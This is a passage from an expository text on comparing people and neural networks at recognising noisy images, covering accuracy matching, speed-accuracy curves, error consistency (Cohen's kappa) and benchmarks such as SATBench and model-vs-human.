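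The test of units needs no participants. A researcher could retrain Kumbhar and colleagues' network with noise of up to 0.15 on the original pixels, then test it at 0.5. If its accuracy hardly drops, the published figure stands and the network's tolerance needs another explanation. If it drops steeply, the factor of 15 is probably wrong.

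## Comparing people and networks within the same accuracy range

Kumbhar and colleagues had a reason for giving their network so much more noise than the person. They wanted to know whether a network's accuracy grows with computation as a person's grows with time, which is hard to see when one observer is nearly always right and the other is often wrong. With noise levels that brought both into the same accuracy range, they found that the two had a "very similar" speed-accuracy tradeoff, meaning that accuracy rose in much the same way with the time or computation allowed. The argument for this practice, accuracy matching, has three premises:

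1. Scores near 100% or near chance hide differences between observers.
2. With a suitable amount of noise for each observer, both score in a range where differences would show.
3. If accuracy then rises with time in the same way for both, they process the pictures in a similar way.

Kumbhar and colleagues conclude only that early exits are a promising model of human reaction time. This is more cautious than the third premise, but it still depends on how much a match can show, because the match is their main evidence.

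### Scores near the limits

The same benefit from extra time can raise accuracy by different amounts, depending on the starting accuracy. Suppose extra time always multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. It then raises an accuracy of 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but raises 98% only to 99.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. An observer who can't see the picture at all can only guess, and gets 10% right however long the deadline is.

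The comparison only requires both observers' accuracy to be well away from chance and 100%, not equal. A researcher could give a person and a network the same noise and, if they scored 45% and 75%, compare their odds of being correct instead of the percentages. Near 100%, testing more pictures also helps because it makes small differences measurable. Matching accuracy is therefore convenient, but it is essential only when one observer is practically perfect or at chance.

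### What noise changes besides accuracy

Vision scientists have long adjusted pictures until observers reach a target accuracy, as in the threshold experiments described earlier. Noise works well for this because experimenters can control its level exactly, and it makes the task harder for any observer without changing the object or the list of classes.

The person and the network in Kumbhar and colleagues' study are hard to compare because they needed very different amounts of noise to reach similar accuracies. At the person's noise level of 0.06, the signal variance is about 16 times the noise variance. At the network's level of 0.75, it is about a tenth of the noise variance, before clipping. The person could see most of the detail in the picture, while the network had to work from coarse patches of light and dark.

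Their errors probably had different causes too, since the deadline and the ten keys seem to have caused many of the person's. For example, a person might get 90% right with unlimited time and finish looking at the picture by 600 ms. Under the earlier model of lost answers, if the share of lost answers fell from 68% at 600 ms to 52% at 1,000 ms, accuracy would rise from 36% to 48%, although the person would see nothing more in the extra time. The network's accuracy, however, rises because it does more computation on the picture. The two curves could therefore coincide even if the person's mostly reflected finding a key and the network's mostly reflected recognising an object.

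A network can match people's accuracy without any noise in the pictures. If a network gets 90% of clean pictures right and we replace half its answers with random guesses, it scores 50%, close to most of the people in the experiment. The random guesses don't make it more like a person.

### From milliseconds to operations

To draw both observers on one graph, Kumbhar and colleagues converted the person's time into network computation:

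F = (11/600)(T − 400),

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in millions and T is the time in milliseconds. They adjusted both constants by eye until the curves lined up. Solving for T gives T = 400 + 600F/11, so the first exit, at 3.56 million operations, corresponds to about 594 ms, and the last, at 12.21 million, to about 1,066 ms.

Only three of the five human deadlines (600, 800 and 1,000 ms) fall within that range. A deadline of 400 ms corresponds to no computation, and 200 ms to a negative amount. The comparison therefore relies on three human scores and seven exits for each pair of curves. Kumbhar and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the network would be at chance at zero operations, so there are no measurements of the network between 400 and 594 ms, where its curve rises from chance. The timing is also imprecise, because a person's answer counted if it came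 up to 100 ms before or after the beep, while the exits are on average only 79 ms apart on the converted scale.

The conversion spreads a single pass through 15 layers over 666 ms, which is probably too long in human terms. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) point out in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* that signals from the eye reach the top of the brain's visual hierarchy in 70 to 100 ms. The longer time may be reasonable if the later exits stand for repeated rounds of processing rather than successive areas of the brain. But then researchers couldn't use anatomy to set the two constants, and would have to estimate them from data that they don't use to judge the match.

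The conversion was not the only adjustment. By weakening the network's early layers, Kumbhar and colleagues also made a gradual, human-looking rise more likely.

### Two different curves that match

A made-up example shows how much these adjustments can hide. Suppose a person's accuracy follows an exponential curve, the form that Brian McElree and Marisa Carrasco fitted to people's performance in a visual search task:

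person = 10% + 40% × (1 − e^(−(T − 400)/200)).

Suppose the network follows a different law:

network = 10% + a × F/(F + b).

The experimenter can change a, the height of the network's curve, by changing the noise. The scale factor in the conversion determines how many milliseconds b corresponds to. With Kumbhar and colleagues' conversion, a = 50.8% and b = 3.7 million operations, the accuracies are as follows.

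| Time allowed | Person | Network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ms | 35.3% | 35.3% | 0.0 |
| 800 ms | 44.6% | 43.8% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 ms | 48.0% | 48.0% | 0.0 |
| 2,000 ms | 50.0% | 55.1% | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 60.8% | 10.8 |

The person's and the network's accuracy curves are practically the same at the three deadlines. To detect the 0.8-point difference at 800 ms, each observer would have to classify about 29,000 pictures at that deadline, but each block in the experiment had 100 trials. However, the person has almost stopped improving after a second, while the network would gain another 13 points.

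Changing the network's speed wouldn't prevent the match either. If the network needed twice as many operations for each gain in accuracy, a scale factor of 22/600 would give the same overlap. Almost any curve that starts at chance, rises and levels off could therefore match. The exceptions are curves that are already flat at the first exit, fall at later exits or stay at chance until near the end. Weakening the early layers made a curve that is flat from the start less likely.

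For a single pair of curves, the experimenters could adjust three numbers (the two constants and the network's noise) to fit three human scores, so a good fit would test nothing. But Human#2 was tested at four noise levels, and the same two constants had to fit all four. If each level gets its own matching noise for the network, six adjustable numbers have to fit twelve scores, so the full graph is better evidence than any single pair of curves. It is still hard to say how good the match is, because Kumbhar and colleagues judged it by eye and report no measure of fit.

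### SATBench: the same pictures for people and networks

SATBench, the same group's larger test with ImageNet photographs, removed much of this freedom. Subramanian and colleagues kept data from 148 participants, of whom 58 saw colour and grey photographs, 45 saw low-contrast grey ones with noise and 45 saw blurred ones. Participants had to click one of 16 buttons, one for each class, when they heard a beep after 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms.

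The networks classified the same photographs with the same noise as people did, so the comparison didn't require pairing a weak noise with a strong one. Each network gave five answers, each using more computation than the last, and Subramanian and colleagues paired these in order with the five deadlines. This pairing is still a choice, since it treats the 400 ms between the first two deadlines as one step, the same as the 200 ms between each later pair.

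They tested four designs. The first was MSDNet, the early-exit network from the CIFAR-10 experiment, this time with five exits. SCAN also has early exits, each with an attention mechanism that picks out the features useful at that depth. ConvRNN runs the picture through the same layers repeatedly. CNet is a cascaded network, a design that Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021) introduced in *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*.

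In an ordinary network, each layer finishes before the next one starts, but in a cascaded network all the blocks of layers work at once, and each passes on its result with a delay. Connections that skip over blocks have no delay, so a rough version of the picture reaches the output after the first step. On the second step, the later blocks begin to refine it using incomplete results from the earlier ones. Iuzzolino and colleagues used a network with eight blocks, whose answer settled after nine steps. They trained it to make each answer match the one a step later, which is an easier target for the early steps than the correct class.

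Subramanian and colleagues compared the networks with people in three ways. The first was the curve-fit error,

e = average over noise levels of √(average over deadlines of (human accuracy − network accuracy)²).

The second was a rank correlation, which measures whether a person and a network have high and low accuracies for the same classes at the same deadlines. The third was steepness, the average curvature of a smooth curve fitted to the accuracies.

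The cascaded networks fitted best, with the lowest curve-fit errors and the only class-by-class correlations above 0.5. MSDNet, which had appeared to match a person on CIFAR-10, did badly here because its curve rose very steeply at first and then hardly changed. If Subramanian and colleagues left its early layers at full strength, that alone might explain the difference.

The curve-fit error mixes the height of a curve with its shape, a weakness that accuracy matching would address. Suppose a person scores 20%, 35%, 45%, 52% and 56% at the five deadlines. A network that scores 15 points higher at every deadline has a curve of the same shape, but its error is 15 points. A network that scores 41.6% at every deadline has a smaller error, 13 points, even though it doesn't improve with time. Lowering the better network's average accuracy to the person's would show that its curve has the same shape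 as the person's.

The steepness results are more informative. People's steepness was nearly the same at every level of noise and blur, so shortening the deadline lowered their accuracy in about the same way whether the pictures were easy or hard. None of the networks reproduced this. The cascaded networks were in the human range but not constant, SCAN's curves were much too gradual, and MSDNet's steepness changed considerably between medium and strong noise. Steepness depends on the units of the time axis, so whether a network is steeper than a person depends on how its steps are paired with deadlines. Whether steepness stays constant as the noise changes depends much less on that pairing, but testing it requires more than one noise level.

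### RTNet: tuned to human accuracy, tested on other things

Matching accuracy is more useful if researchers then test something they did not tune. Rafiei and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in noise. Sixty people saw a digit from 1 to 8 for 300 ms, then answered with no deadline but with instructions to favour either speed or accuracy. Each person saw 480 pictures twice, half with weak noise and half with strong noise.

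The network, RTNet, has no fixed weights. At each step it draws a new set of weights at random from distributions it learned in training, classifies the picture with them and adds the resulting score for each digit to a running total:

total for digit i = aᵢ,₁ + aᵢ,₂ + … + aᵢ,ₙ,

where aᵢ,ₙ is the score for digit i at step n. The network answers as soon as one total reaches a threshold, and the number of steps is its response time. This was 6.5 steps on average and ranged from 1 to 35. A higher threshold makes it slower and more accurate, because chance errors in single steps tend to cancel out.

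Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with MSDNet, CNet and BLNet, which reprocesses the picture through recurrent connections. For each design, they adjusted two noise levels and two thresholds until its accuracy was close to the human average in all four conditions. They drew the noise from a uniform distribution, and the table gives the width of its range.

| Observer | Weak noise | Strong noise | Strong ÷ weak |
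|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| RTNet | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| CNet | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.3 |
| BLNet | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| MSDNet | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The networks' noise may be on a different scale from the people's, since the networks received normalised pictures. The last column gives the ratio by which the noise had to grow to cause roughly the same drop in accuracy, and this ratio does not depend on the units. CNet's accuracy fell faster with noise than people's, and BLNet's fell more slowly. After the researchers tuned each network separately, these differences no longer appeared in the networks' accuracy.

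Tuning made the networks' accuracy agree with people's, so that agreement isn't evidence for any of the networks. The evidence comes from response times and from single pictures. People took longer on average when they were wrong than when they were right, and so did RTNet, CNet and BLNet. MSDNet was slower when it was right, because most of its errors came from answers at early exits. This counts against Kumbhar and colleagues' proposal to use early exits as a model of human reaction time. A plot of average accuracy against time doesn't show this difference between MSDNet and people.

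RTNet was also the only network whose answers varied when it was given the same picture again. It changed its answer on 20% of the pictures, compared with 36% for people. Its accuracy, response times and confidence on individual pictures followed people's more closely than the other networks' did.

The tuning used the average of all sixty people. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, explain that RTNet takes too much computing time to fit to each person separately. An average curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has. Suppose five people each jump from 10% to 50% accuracy, one at 500 ms, one at 600 ms and so on up to 900 ms. Their average rises by 8 points at each of those times, so a network with a gradual curve would match the average but none of the five people.

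### Limited viewing and full noise curves

Researchers can also lower human accuracy by limiting how long people see the picture, while letting them answer in their own time. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) did this with photographs of ten kinds of everyday object. Twenty-five people saw each photograph for 50 or 200 ms, then a pink screen intended to interrupt further processing. The class names and their keys stayed on the screen, and the networks had to choose among the same classes.

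People got 86% right when they saw each image for 50 ms and 92% when they saw it for 200 ms. At 200 ms, they scored higher than every network except CoCa, which had learned from pictures and captions. At 50 ms, CoCa and two vision transformers scored higher than people, although the evidence for these leads was weak or absent.

The study showed each image for 200 ms because human vision is thought to work mostly in one forward pass at that timescale, as the tested networks do. If so, the limit makes people's processing, as well as their scores, more like the networks'. Limiting viewing time also avoids the errors caused by a beep, since people can take as long as they want to find the key. But this method can't be used to measure how accuracy depends on the time allowed for an answer, which Kumbhar and colleagues wanted to model.

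The most informative but most laborious method is to measure each observer's accuracy over a wide range of noise. Researchers can then find the noise level at which the network and the person each reach 80%, 60% or 45%, and divide the network's level by the person's at each accuracy. Matching them at a single accuracy is misleading unless this ratio is the same at every accuracy, in which case one number describes the difference between them. In the rough figures used earlier, noise-trained networks fall from 80% to 45% as the noise grows from 0.14 to 0.75, a factor of 5.4. If a person's accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the noise doubled, the ratio would be 2.7 times as large at 45% as at 80%.

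| Method | What is the same for both | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same noisy pictures (SATBench) | pictures and classes | accuracy, which may be near a limit for one observer |
| Limited viewing, untimed answer | pictures and classes, perhaps also the type of processing | accuracy, and any further processing after the picture disappears |
| Noise tuned to each observer (Kumbhar and colleagues, RTNet) | accuracy, at least roughly | the pictures and the causes of errors |
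| Full accuracy-against-noise curves | the set of noise levels and the classes | the noise needed for a given accuracy, which is the result |

### What makes a comparison fair

Two observers can score differently because one lacks an ability or because the test prevents one from showing an ability it has. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to people and machines. Accuracy at the beep measures performance. If people score 45% because they can't find the right key in time, their score is little guide to how well they see through noise.

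*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* follows Firestone's advice to put similar constraints on both sides. For noisy CIFAR-10, that could mean letting people answer without a time limit, or making the network answer at random as often as people do when shown a word instead of a picture. Either would be fairer than compensating for people's keyboard errors by adding noise to the network's pictures.

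A 2021 example from Christina Funke and colleagues seems to support tuning the pictures separately for people and networks. Earlier researchers had reported that when a very small crop of a photograph shrinks slightly, people's recognition collapses but a network's accuracy drops much less. However, they had tested the network on crops at the limit of what people could recognise. When Funke and colleagues used the same kind of search to find crops at the network's own limit, its accuracy dropped about as sharply as people's. Using different pictures made the comparison fairer because they were chosen by the same procedure. Kumbhar and colleagues, by contrast, adjusted their conversion until the curves agreed, even though that agreement was what they wanted to test.

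Funke and colleagues also distinguish what is sufficient for a behaviour from what is necessary. If an early-exit network produced a human-like curve without special adjustments, it would show that early exits are sufficient to produce one, but people might still produce it in another way.

Excusing people's errors can go too far, however. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do. It would be unfair to blame awkward keys for a person's 45% but treat a network's sharp drop in accuracy on noisy images as proof that it can't recognise objects. The experiments with noise training suggest that the network may only lack training on such images.

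Researchers can't equalise every constraint on people and networks. People have to respond with their fingers, which networks don't, and they can't forget a lifetime of seeing. How much this matters depends on the question. A company deciding whether people or a network should sort its grainy photographs can test both under ordinary working conditions, without matching them. Matching is for researchers who want to learn how people see, and they have to show that what they equalised isn't what they wanted to explain.

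### Reporting a match

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about how algorithms compare with people need rigorous tests of both on the same task. For accuracy matching, the problems above suggest these rules:

1. Report the noise for each observer on the same pixel scale, and the ratio between them at several accuracies. A graph of matched curves without these figures hides the largest difference between the observers, which for Kumbhar and colleagues was a factor of about 12.
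2. Report how accurate the same people are on clean pictures and without a deadline, and measure how often they press a wrong or random key. Otherwise nobody can tell how many of their errors the noise caused.
3. List everything that was adjusted to get the match, including changes to the network's design, and compare the number of adjustments with the number of human scores.
4. Set the adjustable numbers at one noise level and test them at the others. Kumbhar and colleagues could have set their two constants and a noise factor of 12.5 using the person's scores at 0.04. The person's curves at 0.08 and 0.16 should then match the network's at 1.0 and 2.0, and the two should also match on clean pictures, with nothing left to adjust. That would give nine human scores to test the match.
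5. Show each person's curve as well as the average, and report how well one person's curve predicts another's. A network can't be expected to fit a person much better than other people do.
6. Decide in advance how large a difference would count as a failure, and test enough pictures to detect it. At an accuracy near 45%, detecting a 5-point difference between two observers takes about 800 pictures each per deadline.
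7. Test at least one thing that the tuning did not fix, such as whether wrong answers are slower than right ones, or whether steepness stays constant as the noise grows.

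## Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different pictures. If each misses five of the same ten pictures, they may miss the same five or have no errors in common. Researchers can therefore match a person and a network for accuracy and still test whether the two fail on the same pictures. The standard measure for this is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) for comparing networks with people.

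### How error consistency works

Both observers classify the same pictures, and the researcher marks each answer as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was left to gain:

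κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

Cohen's kappa (κ), which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, can show whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Observers agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, and a negative κ means each tends to succeed where the other fails. For example, if both observers get 70% of 1,000 pictures right, they would agree on 580 by chance. If they agree on 706, κ is (0.706 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.30.

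Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two have equal accuracy, κ equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.30 amounts to copying on 30% of the pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann argue that two observers who use the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove a shared strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can use different methods and always produce the same list. But if many errors are slips, two observers can also share a strategy and make different errors. For example, two people might fail on the same 10% of the pictures when given enough time. If each then runs out of time on half of the pictures and guesses, both score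 50% and their κ falls from 1 to 0.09. In Kumbhar and colleagues' experiment, the share of answers lost may also have been about half. A κ between a person and a network therefore means little without the κ between two people tested in the same way.

### How unequal accuracies limit κ

If one observer gets 90% of the pictures right and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 60% of the pictures. They must agree on at least 40%, because their right answers have to overlap. The expected agreement is 50%, so κ cannot exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 or fall below −0.2. In general, the highest possible agreement is 1 − |p₁ − p₂| and the lowest is |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. Two observers who both get 70% right can agree on every picture, which would give a κ of 1.

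| Accuracies | Expected agreement | Possible agreement | Possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 50% | 40% to 60% | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 70% and 70% | 58% | 40% to 100% | −0.43 to 1 |
| 90.1% and 60.9% (Ho-Phuoc's person and best network in noise of 0.05) | 59% | 51% to 71% | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| 45% and 95% (a rushed person and a strong network) | 46% | 40% to 50% | −0.10 to 0.08 |

This is a good reason to match accuracies, besides avoiding scores near 100% or chance. A κ of 0.08 would be the highest possible between the observers in the last row, but between two observers at 70% accuracy it would mean that they fail on the same images only slightly more often than expected by chance.

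Geirhos and colleagues also derived looser limits on κ from the expected agreement alone. Accuracies of 90% and 50% give an expected agreement of 50%, but so do two accuracies of 50%, which allow any κ from −1 to 1. Interpreting κ therefore requires knowing both accuracies.

Matching accuracy by giving a person and a network different amounts of noise makes their errors harder to compare, because error consistency requires both to classify the same pictures. In the pair that Kumbhar and colleagues matched, the person saw noise of about 0.06 and the network about 0.75. A researcher could still compare their answers photograph by photograph, but a disagreement might be due to the difference in noise alone. It would be cleaner to give both the same noisy files and match accuracy by choosing a weaker or stronger network.

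Klein and colleagues recommend images on which people are right half the time, because κ then equals the share of answers that the network copied from people, whatever the network's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret, but κ is still limited, because a network with 90% accuracy can copy at most 20% of the answers of a person with 50% accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

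### Networks agree more with one another than with people

The first results came from experiments in which ten people saw altered photographs for 200 ms each and sorted them into 16 classes. The pictures were outlines, black silhouettes, or photographs with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues compared the people's answers with those of sixteen convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. People agreed with one another well beyond chance. The networks agreed with one another even more, although they were less accurate. Agreement between networks and people was close to chance (κ near zero) for the outlines and the mixed pictures.

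The recurrent network CORnet-S did no better at matching people's errors. It was then described as the best model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects, but its errors resembled those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%. With these accuracies, κ could be as high as 0.56, so people and networks could still agree much more often than chance despite the difference in accuracy.

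In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a much larger comparison, a benchmark called model-vs-human. It covers 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered picture, including noisy ones. Typically, four to six people classified each kind. The main conclusion was that people agree more with one another than with networks about which pictures are hard.

Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping to test how certain these results are. They recalculated every κ and the final averages on 10,000 new samples of the pictures, each drawn at random with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was less certain, since each network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On average, the new rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 with the original one, so about 94% of the pairs of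 networks kept their order. On Brain-Score, another benchmark that uses these data, any of the top ten networks could have been second.

Single experiments are much less certain than these averages. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the confidence interval for κ between one pair of observers was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer. Some of the gap must come from differences in accuracy. They point out that people's accuracies tend to be closer to one another than to the networks', so κ should be higher between people even if networks used the same strategy.

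### Blurring the network's pictures

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the model-vs-human pictures before giving them to networks, while the people had seen them unblurred. The result helps to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of what an observer can see. The best network was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on pictures with captions.

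| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's and lowered its accuracy to exactly the human average. The matching accuracy does not seem to be the only reason κ rose. In the same table, Imagen, blurred OpenCLIP and people have practically the same accuracy, yet their κ with people ranges from 0.31 to 0.43. Wolff and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes the coarse structure and keeps the fine detail. It lowered accuracy drastically and gave low values of κ. Whether a less accurate network makes more human-like errors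 therefore depends on which information it loses.

Wolff and colleagues think this is because people who see a picture for 200 ms hardly use its finest detail. The eye's optics and the early stages of vision weaken high spatial frequencies. The best blur roughly reproduced people's measured sensitivity to different frequencies at that viewing time. When they used the measured sensitivity itself as the filter, κ was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur. They also trained a filter to maximise κ and reached 0.38, but they trained and tested it on the same pictures and human answers, so this is probably somewhat too high.

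Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, and this alone could explain why its errors were human-like. Shrinking OpenCLIP's pictures to the same size raised its κ above Imagen's. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors were human-like because it had learned to generate pictures.

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they already lack this fine detail. Blurring them would probably raise κ less, and people and networks might agree more even without blurring. These experiments don't test this.

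### Pictures that are equally hard for people

Benchmarks usually average κ over many kinds and strengths of distortion, although a given severity level may be easy for people with one kind and hopeless with another. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put them all on one scale based on how much human accuracy drops. They used 14 of the model-vs-human distortions, with four people per condition, and first converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)). The score of a condition is then

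Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) ÷ SD of the logits without.

This standard measure of effect size is called Glass's Δ. On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.5%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone had the same accuracy in a condition, the scores would be as follows.

| Human accuracy | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 0 |
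| 75% | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (chance with 16 classes) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

The Δ scale needs a baseline measured under the same conditions as the scores compared with it. If the baseline were the spread among Ho-Phuoc's sixty students, the person who scored 90.1% in noise would have a Δ of about −2, and a person who scored 45% in Kumbhar and colleagues' experiment would have a Δ of about −11. Much of the second figure would be due to that experiment's one-second deadline, because the students had no time limit.

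Xu and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores, and four curves fitted best. They call the groups reference, near, far and extreme. The reference group contains pictures that people find about as easy as undistorted ones. In the near group people's accuracy drops moderately, in the far group it drops a lot, and in the extreme group it is at chance. The researchers left the extreme group out of the comparison with networks because people's errors aren't meaningful when they can't see the object. The far group is less clearly defined than the others because few conditions fall in that range.

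Xu and colleagues used κ together with a stricter measure, misclassification agreement. This is how often two observers chose the same wrong class, among only the pictures both got wrong, and it is also corrected for chance. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they agree according to κ but not according to misclassification agreement. For each network, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average between people.

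The ranking of 31 networks changed with the difficulty. On the near pictures, convolutional networks and vision-language networks (those trained on pictures with text) made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. On the far pictures, the transformers matched the vision-language networks, and the convolutional networks ranked below both. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all agree with the order given here, so the introduction is presumably mistaken. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network, but one network out of nine is unlikely to have decided the ranking.

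The change is clear with uniform noise. Convolutional networks scored high on both measures in the near group, but in the far group their κ with people was almost zero. Their accuracy may explain much of this. Xu and colleagues equalised the difficulty for people, not for networks, and earlier experiments found that the accuracy of convolutional networks trained on clean pictures collapses in strong uniform noise. If people get 50% right and a network is at chance, κ cannot exceed 0.125, and dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for this limit.

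The evidence on people in uniform noise is less clear. Xu and colleagues report in one place that agreement between people falls sharply in the far group, and in another that it hardly changes. The first statement covers all noise levels and the second only one chosen level per group, which may explain the difference. Each condition had only four people, so each average is based on six pairs.

These results apply only broadly to noisy CIFAR-10. They came from tests with uniform instead of Gaussian noise and much larger photographs, which gave both people and networks more pixels to average over. Researchers would have to measure the regimes again for 32 × 32 images.

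### Agreement between people as a ceiling

Xu and colleagues treat the agreement between people as the upper limit for a network, and conclude that no network comes close to it. Agreement between people is a sensible reference, but a network can exceed it. Suppose each person follows a typical pattern of human errors on a random 65% of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. Two people then both follow the pattern on 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of the pictures, so their κ is 0.42. A network that followed the pattern on every picture would have a κ of 0.65 with each person, because it would match the typical pattern more closely than any one person does.

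Wolff and colleagues calculated the actual maximum for model-vs-human by working out which right and wrong answers would agree best with those of the people tested. The maximum was a κ of 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, compared with 0.43 between people. Both numbers are close to those in the example. The maximum falls as a network becomes more accurate than people and reaches zero at 100%, because the network then has no errors in common with people.

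On at least one task, some recent networks agree with people as much as people agree with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 networks on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four of the networks were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the people's κ. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. The other 30 had a median κ of 78% of the human figure.

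The strongest networks had values of 0.54 to 0.59, which is within the human range, since the person who agreed most with the rest of the group had 0.616. The test used 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the top four networks is uncertain. The result contradicts a general claim that no network comes close to human agreement. But silhouettes contain no noise, and different networks came first on Athreya and Malladi's other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three objects.

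### What the human answers to clean CIFAR-10 pictures allow

CIFAR-10H, the set with about 51 human answers for each clean test picture, makes it possible to estimate how hard every picture is for people. A researcher can compare these estimates with a network's errors using

κ = 2 × Cov(m, h) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where m is 1 if the network gets a picture right and 0 if it doesn't, h is the share of people who get it right, and Cov is the covariance of the two over all pictures. Athreya and Malladi used this form, and on their data it differed by at most 0.013 from the average of separate comparisons with each person.

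High accuracy is the main obstacle to comparing people's errors with a network's. People average 95% on these pictures, so a network with 99.6% accuracy could have a κ of at most 0.14, while a small network with 94% could reach 0.90. A network trained in a few seconds is therefore a better choice for this comparison than one of the most accurate available.

The number of students who missed each picture in Ho-Phuoc's experiment gives a rough value for κ between people. The students were wrong on 6.1% of the pictures on average. If their errors were unrelated, two of them would both be wrong on 0.37% of the pictures, but the counts imply 1.89%. This gives

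κ = (0.0189 − 0.0037) ÷ (0.061 × 0.939) = 0.27.

Wrong labels explain part of this agreement, because everybody who recognises a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. Without the 29 pictures that all six students missed, κ would be 0.23. Ho-Phuoc's best network made about 108 errors on the pictures that no student missed and about 196 on the rest. Its κ with a student could be from 0.03 to 0.30, depending on which of the remaining pictures it got wrong. If the 196 errors were spread evenly over them, κ would be 0.09, well below the value between students.

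Human answers also allow comparisons by class. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, used CIFAR-10H to calculate how often people mistake each class for every other class. They compared these rates with the errors of networks that had learned from unlabelled images and then classified new ones using ten examples per class. They conclude that what these networks learn aligns well with human recognition.

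A person and a network can confuse the same classes without failing on the same images. If each mistakes 50 of the 1,000 cats for dogs, their confusion tables have the same number in that entry. But if their errors are unrelated, both will misclassify the same cat in only two or three cases.

### Errors on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures

The accuracies that Ho-Phuoc and Kumbhar et al. report for noisy pictures don't show whether people and networks failed on the same ones. CIFAR-10H can't show this either, because it contains only people's answers to clean pictures, and noise doesn't make every picture harder by the same amount. People should still recognize a white ship on a dark sea in noise that hides a brown bird in a tree, even if they find both easy to recognize without noise.

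Ho-Phuoc's test would be easier to reanalyse, if the individual answers still exist and the person and the networks saw the same noisy files. With 1,000 pictures, κ would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the errors were unrelated, small enough to distinguish zero from the maximum of 0.29. But only one person took part, so there would be no agreement between people to compare it with. Kumbhar and colleagues tested five people, but each saw about 500 pictures drawn at random from the 10,000, so any two of them would have seen only about 25 of the same pictures.

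A new experiment could use a single noise level for people and the network. By the rough figures used earlier, at σ = 0.10 a noise-trained network would get about 86% right and a person without a time limit about 78%. Those accuracies allow a κ of up to about 0.7. Several people and the network should classify the same 1,000 image files, saved with the noise already added. People should also see some of the files twice to measure how often they change their answers, since inconsistent answers limit how closely a person can agree with anyone else. People often changed their answers in Rafiei and colleagues' experiment.

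A second set of files, with the same photographs but new random noise, would help to explain any agreement. If κ between a person and a network is as high when they see different noise on the same photographs as when they see the same noise, the photographs determine which pictures are hard. If κ is higher when they see the same noise, the person and the network are also misled by the same accidental patterns in the noise.
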